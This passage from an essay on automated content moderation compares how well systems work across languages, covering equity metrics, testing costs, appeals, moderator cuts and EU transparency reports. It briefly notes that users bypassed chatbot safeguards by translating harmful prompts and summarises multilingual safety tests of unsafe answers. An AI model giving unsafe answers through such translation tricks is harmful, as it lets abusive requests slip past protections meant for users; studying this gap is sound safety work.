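More labelled data may not be enough to fix this. Across the languages and countries in *HateDay*, systems did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people attacked (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no clear effect. This is suggestive at best, because there were only 12 languages and countries to compare and all eight languages had some data. But it fits the earlier finding that models miss abuse of groups that their training data leave out.

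A classifier's training data also have to match the platform's rules. *HateDay* counted attacks on political groups as hate, and on that definition a classifier built for Nigerian tweets had an average precision of 0.31, compared with 0.09 for Perspective. In the 2026 study, which used Twitter's narrower definition, Perspective was the best system in Nigeria, with a score of only 0.05. The local classifier lost its advantage at least partly because its training data used a definition close to *HateDay*'s.

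Small languages do have the advantage of fewer posts. If a platform gets 20,000 posts a day in one language, 25 people could read them all at 800 each, for about $130,000 a year at the Nairobi wage, plus the cost of weekend cover. At a base rate of 0.29%, only about 58 of those posts would be hateful, so the readers would need second opinions before removing anything. A rough ranking of posts would let a smaller team concentrate on those most likely to be hateful.

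Either way, the platform has to hire people who read the language. Bereket Tsegay received videos in languages he didn't know, and a better ranking would not have helped him judge them. The platform must also recognise the language, which is difficult when people write it in Latin letters or mix it with English.

### Reasons and appeals

Huang argues that accuracy should not be the main goal of a moderation system. Platforms restrict what people can say without the democratic approval that a government can claim, so they need users to accept their decisions as legitimate. Legitimacy mostly requires quick, correct and open decisions in easy cases, but in hard cases, where sensible people disagree, it depends on giving good reasons and letting users take part.

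By Huang's count, the US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases in the 20 years to June 2024, and at least one justice dissented in 26 of them. People can accept the court's decisions without agreeing with all of them, partly because it hears both sides and explains its reasoning. Huang therefore thinks language models could contribute more to moderation by explaining decisions, finding context for reviewers and helping users respond than by making slightly fewer errors.

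This argument is persuasive for posts on which native speakers disagree. It is weaker for the false alarms in the million-post example, because a native speaker would immediately recognise most of them as harmless. The users who wrote those posts need them restored more than they need an explanation. Explanations can also mislead, since the models in the Bangla study justified their labels fluently even when the labels were wrong.

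Appeals also need human reviewers. If a platform removed every post that the first hypothetical model flagged, and one in ten users whose posts were wrongly removed appealed, reviewers would receive about 5,000 valid appeals for every million posts. Seven people who read the language could handle these in a day if each reviewed 800.

A stated reason could have helped the Urdu newspaper in Hyderabad, but the reviewers didn't have to give one. A model could have shown the administrator which sentence it had flagged, and the administrator could have replied that the sentence reported a spokesman's announcement. But someone who reads Urdu would still have needed time to consider that reply and authority to restore the post.

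## Whether automated review narrows or widens the gap between languages

An Urdu speaker whose harmless post is removed has a complaint regardless of how the platform treats English speakers. Platforms run the same systems across many languages, and people disagree about whether this narrows or widens the gap in how speakers of those languages are treated. Automation could bring review to languages that have never had it, or it could replace the few moderators who understood a language with a model that handles it poorly.

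### Equal on one measure, unequal on another

The gap between languages is the difference in how often moderation goes wrong. It can mean a difference in F1 scores, false positive rates or the share of rule-breaking posts that a system misses, and it can narrow on one of these measures while widening on another.

Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, suggest two ways to compare a language with English. Both of them work for online platforms, on safety and policy. Their F1 parity ratio compares overall scores:

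F1 parity = F1 in the language / F1 in English

Their equalised odds ratio looks at recall and the false positive rate separately. For each, it divides the smaller of the two languages' figures by the larger, and then keeps the lower result:

equalised odds = min(smaller recall / larger recall, smaller false positive rate / larger false positive rate)

On both measures, 1 means equality. In this invented example, a model checks 10,000 posts in each of three languages:

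| | English | Language X | Language Y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule-breaking posts | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Found | 90 | 50 | 18 |
| Missed | 10 | 50 | 2 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 98 | 10 | 99 |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| F1 score | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| F1 parity with English | | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Equalised odds with English | | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The model misses five times as much abuse in language X as in English, but its F1 score is the same in both because it rarely flags harmless posts in X. If the platform published only false positive rates, the model would appear to work best in X among the three languages.

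The model tells harmful posts from harmless ones just as well in Language Y as in English. Its F1 score is much lower in Y only because a smaller share of posts break the rules, so false alarms make up more of what the model flags. This still matters to users, because about 85% of the flagged posts in Y are harmless, compared with 52% in English.

The equalised odds ratio of 0.10 for X indicates a problem but doesn't identify it. The ratio comes from the false positive rate, which is lower for speakers of X than for English speakers. Mukherjee and Mathew accept that full equality is practically impossible and treat the ratio as a rough guide. Publishing false negatives and false positives separately would make a platform's results easier to understand.

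Even with good figures, whether the gap has narrowed can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose automation cuts the share of abuse that a platform misses from 10% to 4% in English and from 30% to 20% in Tamil. The difference has narrowed from 20 percentage points to 16, but the ratio of the Tamil miss rate to the English rate has grown from three to five. Tamil speakers are better off either way, because the platform misses less abuse in their language.

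### The case for narrowing

People who expect the gap to narrow can argue that many languages have no competent reviewer, and that even a mediocre model is better than nothing. They can also argue that once a platform has a model, it can add languages cheaply, and that models keep improving, so the languages that start behind should catch up.

Many languages have too few human reviewers. In 2018, anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. Facebook had only two people reviewing posts in Sinhala, the country's main language, according to a consultancy Meta hired to investigate, quoted by APC. Staffing has improved since then, but not everywhere. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of reviewers at six companies with estimates of how much people post in each language. It found that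 the smaller platforms left millions of people in the EU without any reviewer for their national language. Even Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, which are widely spoken, had far fewer reviewers per unit of content than English.

Whether a model is better than nothing depends on what the platform lets it do. Automatic removal helps when the post is harmful and hurts when it isn't. If stopping one harmful post is worth w wrongful removals, automatic removal is an improvement only if:

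w > (1 − P) / P

At a precision (P) of 67%, removal is justified only if stopping a harmful post matters more than half as much as avoiding a wrongful removal, which most people would probably accept. At 2%, the figure for the weaker language in the earlier million-post example, it has to matter more than 49 times as much. That might be reasonable for a credible call to burn down a village, but not for an insult.

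An older system, used around 2020 before platforms moderated with large language models, shows how bad precision can get. According to internal Facebook documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen and described by EFF, a US digital rights group, the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, since Facebook can't have deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. For the software to do more good than harm, each correct deletion would then have to outweigh more than three wrongful ones.

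A platform with no reviewers in a language could use the model for milder steps than removal, such as slowing the spread of a post or asking the author to reconsider before publishing. Mistakes would then hurt users less, so a weaker model could still do more good than harm.

### What it costs to add a language

Processing a written post with a language model costs a fraction of a cent, even in Amharic. Testing whether the model works in that language costs more, but not much more by a platform's standards.

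A platform would need about 100 hateful posts to estimate a recall of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. Hateful posts made up 0.29% of the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues sampled. At that rate, native speakers would have to read about 34,500 random posts to find 100 hateful ones. If three people read every post, at 100 posts an hour each, the work would take about 1,035 hours and cost roughly $21,000 at $20 an hour.

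The platform would have to repeat the test as slang changed and run it separately for dialects that differ a lot. Still, the claim that adding a language is cheap seems right even with the cost of a proper test included, so a company has little excuse for switching on a language without one.

### Better chatbots, but not necessarily better moderators

The best evidence that low-resource languages are catching up comes from tests of chatbots. In 2023, researchers translated harmful requests into several languages and found that chatbots gave unsafe answers more often in the low-resource ones. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated this test in *ROK-FORTRESS* with ten large models from 2025 and three small ones from 2024. They compared English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese with Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

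The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of the requests in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the well-resourced ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For every model from OpenAI and Anthropic, the difference was less than one percentage point, and most of these models were marginally safer in the low-resource languages. The paper reports the same for Google's models, but its own list shows a difference of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap remained wider for some other models, at 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 (8B), one of the small models.

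This is real progress in answering requests safely, but not in judging other people's posts. A chatbot that misunderstands a request in Javanese may give a useless answer that still counts as safe, but a moderation model that misunderstands a Javanese post either leaves abuse up or removes something harmless.

A platform that checks billions of posts has good reason to use a small, cheap model, and two of the three small models had large gaps between languages. The third, Gemma 2, had a gap of only 0.7 points, so a small model doesn't necessarily have a large gap. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each have tens of millions of speakers, so the result may not hold for languages with fewer speakers, such as Luo or Quechua.

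Results on moderation itself are less encouraging. Among the open systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested, the gap between languages was wider in more capable models, because the larger guard models did better than smaller ones in most languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. The two findings are compatible. Companies have known since 2023 that users could get past their chatbots' safeguards by translating prompts, and they had a strong incentive to fix this. Fewer people have been checking whether guard models can recognise abuse in romanised Hindi. Models can catch up in low-resource languages, but it seems that someone has to work on the problem.

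In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) accept that models could become more accurate and could spare reviewers from disturbing material, but they consider it an open question whether accuracy will improve.

### The case for widening

The opposite argument is that automated review widens the gap because of the same shortage of people and data. Models make more mistakes in languages where they have less data to learn from. When a platform cuts its reviewers, it loses the people who could have labelled new examples and corrected the model. Users who appeal may have their cases reviewed by the same model. The damage stays hidden because nobody publishes errors by language.

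Models generally do worse in languages with little data, though there are exceptions. But this doesn't show that automation widens the gap, because human reviewers also do worse in these languages. The gap widens only if replacing people with a model helps English more than it helps, say, Kikuyu. That could easily happen if the platform had competent Kikuyu reviewers, but it is less likely if the Kikuyu posts went to someone like Bereket Tsegay, who couldn't understand them.

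The loss of reviewers is easier to document, at least in Europe. Social Media Today reports that Meta's count of EU moderators fell 23%, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its report on the first half of the year. The totals don't show which languages lost people. A team of four that loses one person may have nobody working on Sundays, while a large team can shrink by a quarter and still cover every shift.

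Even a reviewer who handles few posts can be valuable for noticing changes in how people express hatred. A Swahili specialist told Shahid and colleagues that around the time of Kenya's 2007 election, people spread hatred with the word *madoadoa* ("spots"). By the 2022 election, they had switched to phrases from a popular song, including *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"). A model trained on the older posts would have no basis for flagging these phrases until someone pointed out their new meaning.

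### Who decides an appeal

The claim that appeals go back to the same automated system has less support. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* reports that safety teams use language models to help manage appeals and draft notices to users. Helping to manage appeals could mean sorting them or summarising them for a person. Meta says that people will still decide appeals against disabled accounts, but it has not promised this for every removed post.

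In the EU, platforms can't decide users' complaints about removals by automated means alone. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook*, examines the human rights standards behind such requirements. The EU rule doesn't protect a Kiswahili speaker in Kenya. EFF, citing researchers in the region, says that the ways for Arabic speakers to get a wrongful decision corrected have "all but collapsed", but it gives no figures. EFF wants people to decide all appeals.

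Mukherjee and Mathew would compare how often appeals succeed in different languages. This comparison is useful, but equal success rates don't mean that review works equally well. Suppose every user appeals, reviewers restore only posts that were wrongly removed, and 30% of appeals succeed in both German and Amharic. If 30% of the German removals and 60% of the Amharic removals were wrong, the reviewers corrected every German mistake but only half of the Amharic ones. An Amharic speaker whose post was wrongly removed then has half the chance of getting it back that a German speaker has. To find out how many removals were wrong in each language, somebody has to check a random sample of them independently.

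### Why the data are scarce

Shahid and colleagues argue that the shortage of data results largely from choices by companies and governments. The 22 experts they interviewed worked on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua, or on Indian languages more generally. They included academics, start-up founders, and people with experience at Meta, TikTok or OpenAI.

Researchers commonly complained that platforms had made it harder to get the posts they need. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts, and TikTok offered research access only in the United States and Europe. A TikTok employee said that companies had become more protective of their data after ChatGPT came out because they wanted to use it to train their own models. Some researchers gave up studying online harm in their regions. Others copied posts by hand or asked people to donate WhatsApp messages, but the resulting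 datasets were often too small to train a model.

The experts also described weak incentives. Someone who had worked at Meta said that its safety team put the United States first because Western markets brought in most of the revenue. Start-ups said that large companies were often interested in their tools and datasets, but only for free. A Quechua linguist who contacted Google about building a collection of texts said the company suggested that the linguist's group volunteer.

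Shahid and colleagues connect this to colonial governments' suppression of many local languages, which left fewer texts to digitise. Some of the Quechua text that companies use comes from old Bible translations and colonial-era documents, so it would teach a model little about how people insult each other on Facebook today.

The same history can also lead to over-removal. A Meta employee said that Western news mostly mentions *Allahu Akbar* ("God is great") in reports on terrorism. A model trained on those reports may learn to treat the phrase as suspicious, although people use it every day to express joy or grief.

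These interviews are good evidence of the obstacles researchers face, but not of how much each obstacle contributes to the errors. Shahid and colleagues also recruited some participants through others, so their views may be similar. Several of the technical complaints were about older models such as mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which newer language models have surpassed. The complaints about access and money would apply to any model.

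The historical explanation also seems incomplete. It helps explain why a language started with little text, but not why a company that stores billions of Urdu, Tamil or Swahili posts still has few labelled examples. Current incentives explain that better, which is fairly good news because incentives can be changed.

### Could the savings pay for local work?

Automation could also narrow the gap if platforms spent some of the money it saves on the languages that need the most help. Mukherjee and Mathew suggest starting with vulnerable communities, such as those affected by conflict, that depend heavily on a platform whose AI serves them badly. Local speakers could label small, high-quality datasets in short bursts.

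The Financial Times put Meta's expected savings at billions of dollars a year. At $21,000 a language, testing 1,000 languages would cost $21 million, or about 1% of the savings if they came to $2 billion. Labelling training data and paying people to handle appeals would cost much more than testing, but 10% of the savings would still pay for a lot of this work.

Nothing obliges a company to improve moderation in low-resource languages. Mukherjee and Mathew argue that better moderation is good for business because fewer users will leave, but they offer no figures to support this. The accounts that Shahid and colleagues collected suggest that the argument hasn't persuaded companies so far. Members of a small language community may also have no real alternative to Facebook if everyone they know uses it.

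Some local teams can build their own classifiers, as Singapore's government did with LionGuard 2, which beat much larger companies' systems in Singlish. But Singapore is a rich country, and even there the classifier was weaker in Tamil. Engineers in Kenya and Tanzania told Shahid and colleagues that they couldn't buy the necessary graphics processors locally and had to get access through contacts in the United States.

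Regional models can make this cheaper, and Mukherjee and Mathew recommend several, including IndicBERT for Indian languages. A Tamil specialist in the interviews had a low opinion of IndicBERT. The specialist thought a model covering Hindi, Marathi and Tamil would serve Tamil badly because Tamil belongs to a different language family from the other two. Regional models can still favor the region's largest languages.

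Getting platforms to use a local classifier is harder than building one. A team in Nairobi could build an excellent Kikuyu classifier, but it can't remove anything from TikTok unless TikTok adopts it. There is some precedent for this kind of cooperation, such as the AI company Cohere's work with HausaNLP, a group of language researchers, to add African data to its Aya model. Local classifiers are more immediately useful to platforms like JamiiForums in Tanzania, which can decide for themselves what to install.

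### What platforms must publish in the EU

Almost nobody used to publish moderation errors by language, but EU law has started to change that. Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy for each official language of the member states. They must also report how many people moderate content in each applicable official language, along with those people's qualifications and language skills.

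These platforms report twice a year. For a long time they used their own formats, so the European Commission introduced a common template. The first reports to use it were due in late February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked how eight platforms filled in the template for the second half of 2025. The instructions asked for accuracy, precision and recall in all 24 official EU languages. The last three columns give each platform's own overall figures.

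| Platform | Breakdown of automated accuracy | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| TikTok | By country | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| Snapchat | By country | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (user content) | By country | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |
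| Pinterest | None | 92% | 96% | 93% |

(The paper contradicts itself on LinkedIn, saying in one place that it reported by language and in another that it reported by country.)

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% because almost all posts are harmless, even though its systems missed nearly half of what they should have caught. YouTube reported 99% accuracy but caught about one rule-breaking item in 670, if it calculated recall in the usual way. Its recall for adverts was 99.96%, so the two recall figures may well measure different things.

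The platforms calculated all these numbers themselves. Recall is particularly hard to verify because it depends on how thoroughly a company looks for the posts it missed. X's 99% might mean that its systems catch nearly all violations, or that it counted only the violations it already knew about.

### Irish and Maltese

Irish and Maltese are the official EU languages most like low-resource languages elsewhere, with few speakers and little text. Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy for all 24 official languages, including these two, while X reported it for only seven. Trujillo and colleagues don't name those seven, and they published only the overall figures, not those for individual languages.

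Reporting by country is least useful for languages such as Irish and Maltese. Most people in Ireland post in English, so TikTok's figure for Ireland could be excellent even if its systems could not process Irish at all. Malta has the same problem to a lesser degree, because many people there use both Maltese and English. By contrast, a figure for Hungary probably gives a fair idea of how well a system handles Hungarian. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts and used countries as a substitute. TikTok confused language with country even in its file on human reviewers, where it listed Irish under the country code for Ireland.

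The counts of reviewers, though useful, also need care because one person who reads three languages can be counted three times. INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, lists 38 TikTok moderators for Bulgarian and 29 for Croatian. Meta reported that all its moderators were proficient in English, though only 4% worked exclusively in it. Some of its Spanish and Portuguese moderators also handled posts from outside the EU. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators but didn't break the total down by language or explain what they did.

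The EU also has a public database in which platforms must record each decision to restrict content and the reasons for it. The eight platforms submitted about 630 million records for the second half of 2025. *Trading nuance for scale* points out that the law doesn't require platforms to record the language of the post, so researchers can't use these records to compare removals in Irish and English. Facebook and Instagram also marked none of their decisions as fully automated, although their own reports described extensive automation. This makes it hard to compare human and automated decisions in any language.

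### Languages the EU rules leave out

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish moderation figures only for official EU languages, which excludes even Arabic, a language many people in the EU speak. TikTok publishes how many people moderate its content in Croatian, but it wouldn't tell The Christian Science Monitor which African languages its AI covers.

Other countries can make their own rules, but these may not deal with language. India's 2021 rules require large platforms to appoint grievance officers and compliance staff in India. Shahid and colleagues think this pushes companies to move more of their moderation to India. But an officer in Delhi may not read Tamil, and a rule about where staff work doesn't show how often a model is wrong. Local staff can also make it easier for a government to pressure a platform, which is a serious drawback in countries that censor their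 critics.

Shahid and colleagues want transparency reports to include precision and recall for low-resource languages, with local people defining the tests. EFF asks companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, especially in these languages and in conflict zones. It also recommends the Santa Clara Principles, standards drawn up by civil society groups. Under these, a company should automate removals only when it has enough confidence in the quality of the system. The principles are voluntary, and a company can claim to have that confidence without publishing any evidence.

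Meta would find it hard to argue that it can't produce such figures, because it already reports them for Maltese, as EU law requires. Maltese has about half a million speakers, compared with about 80 million for Tamil.
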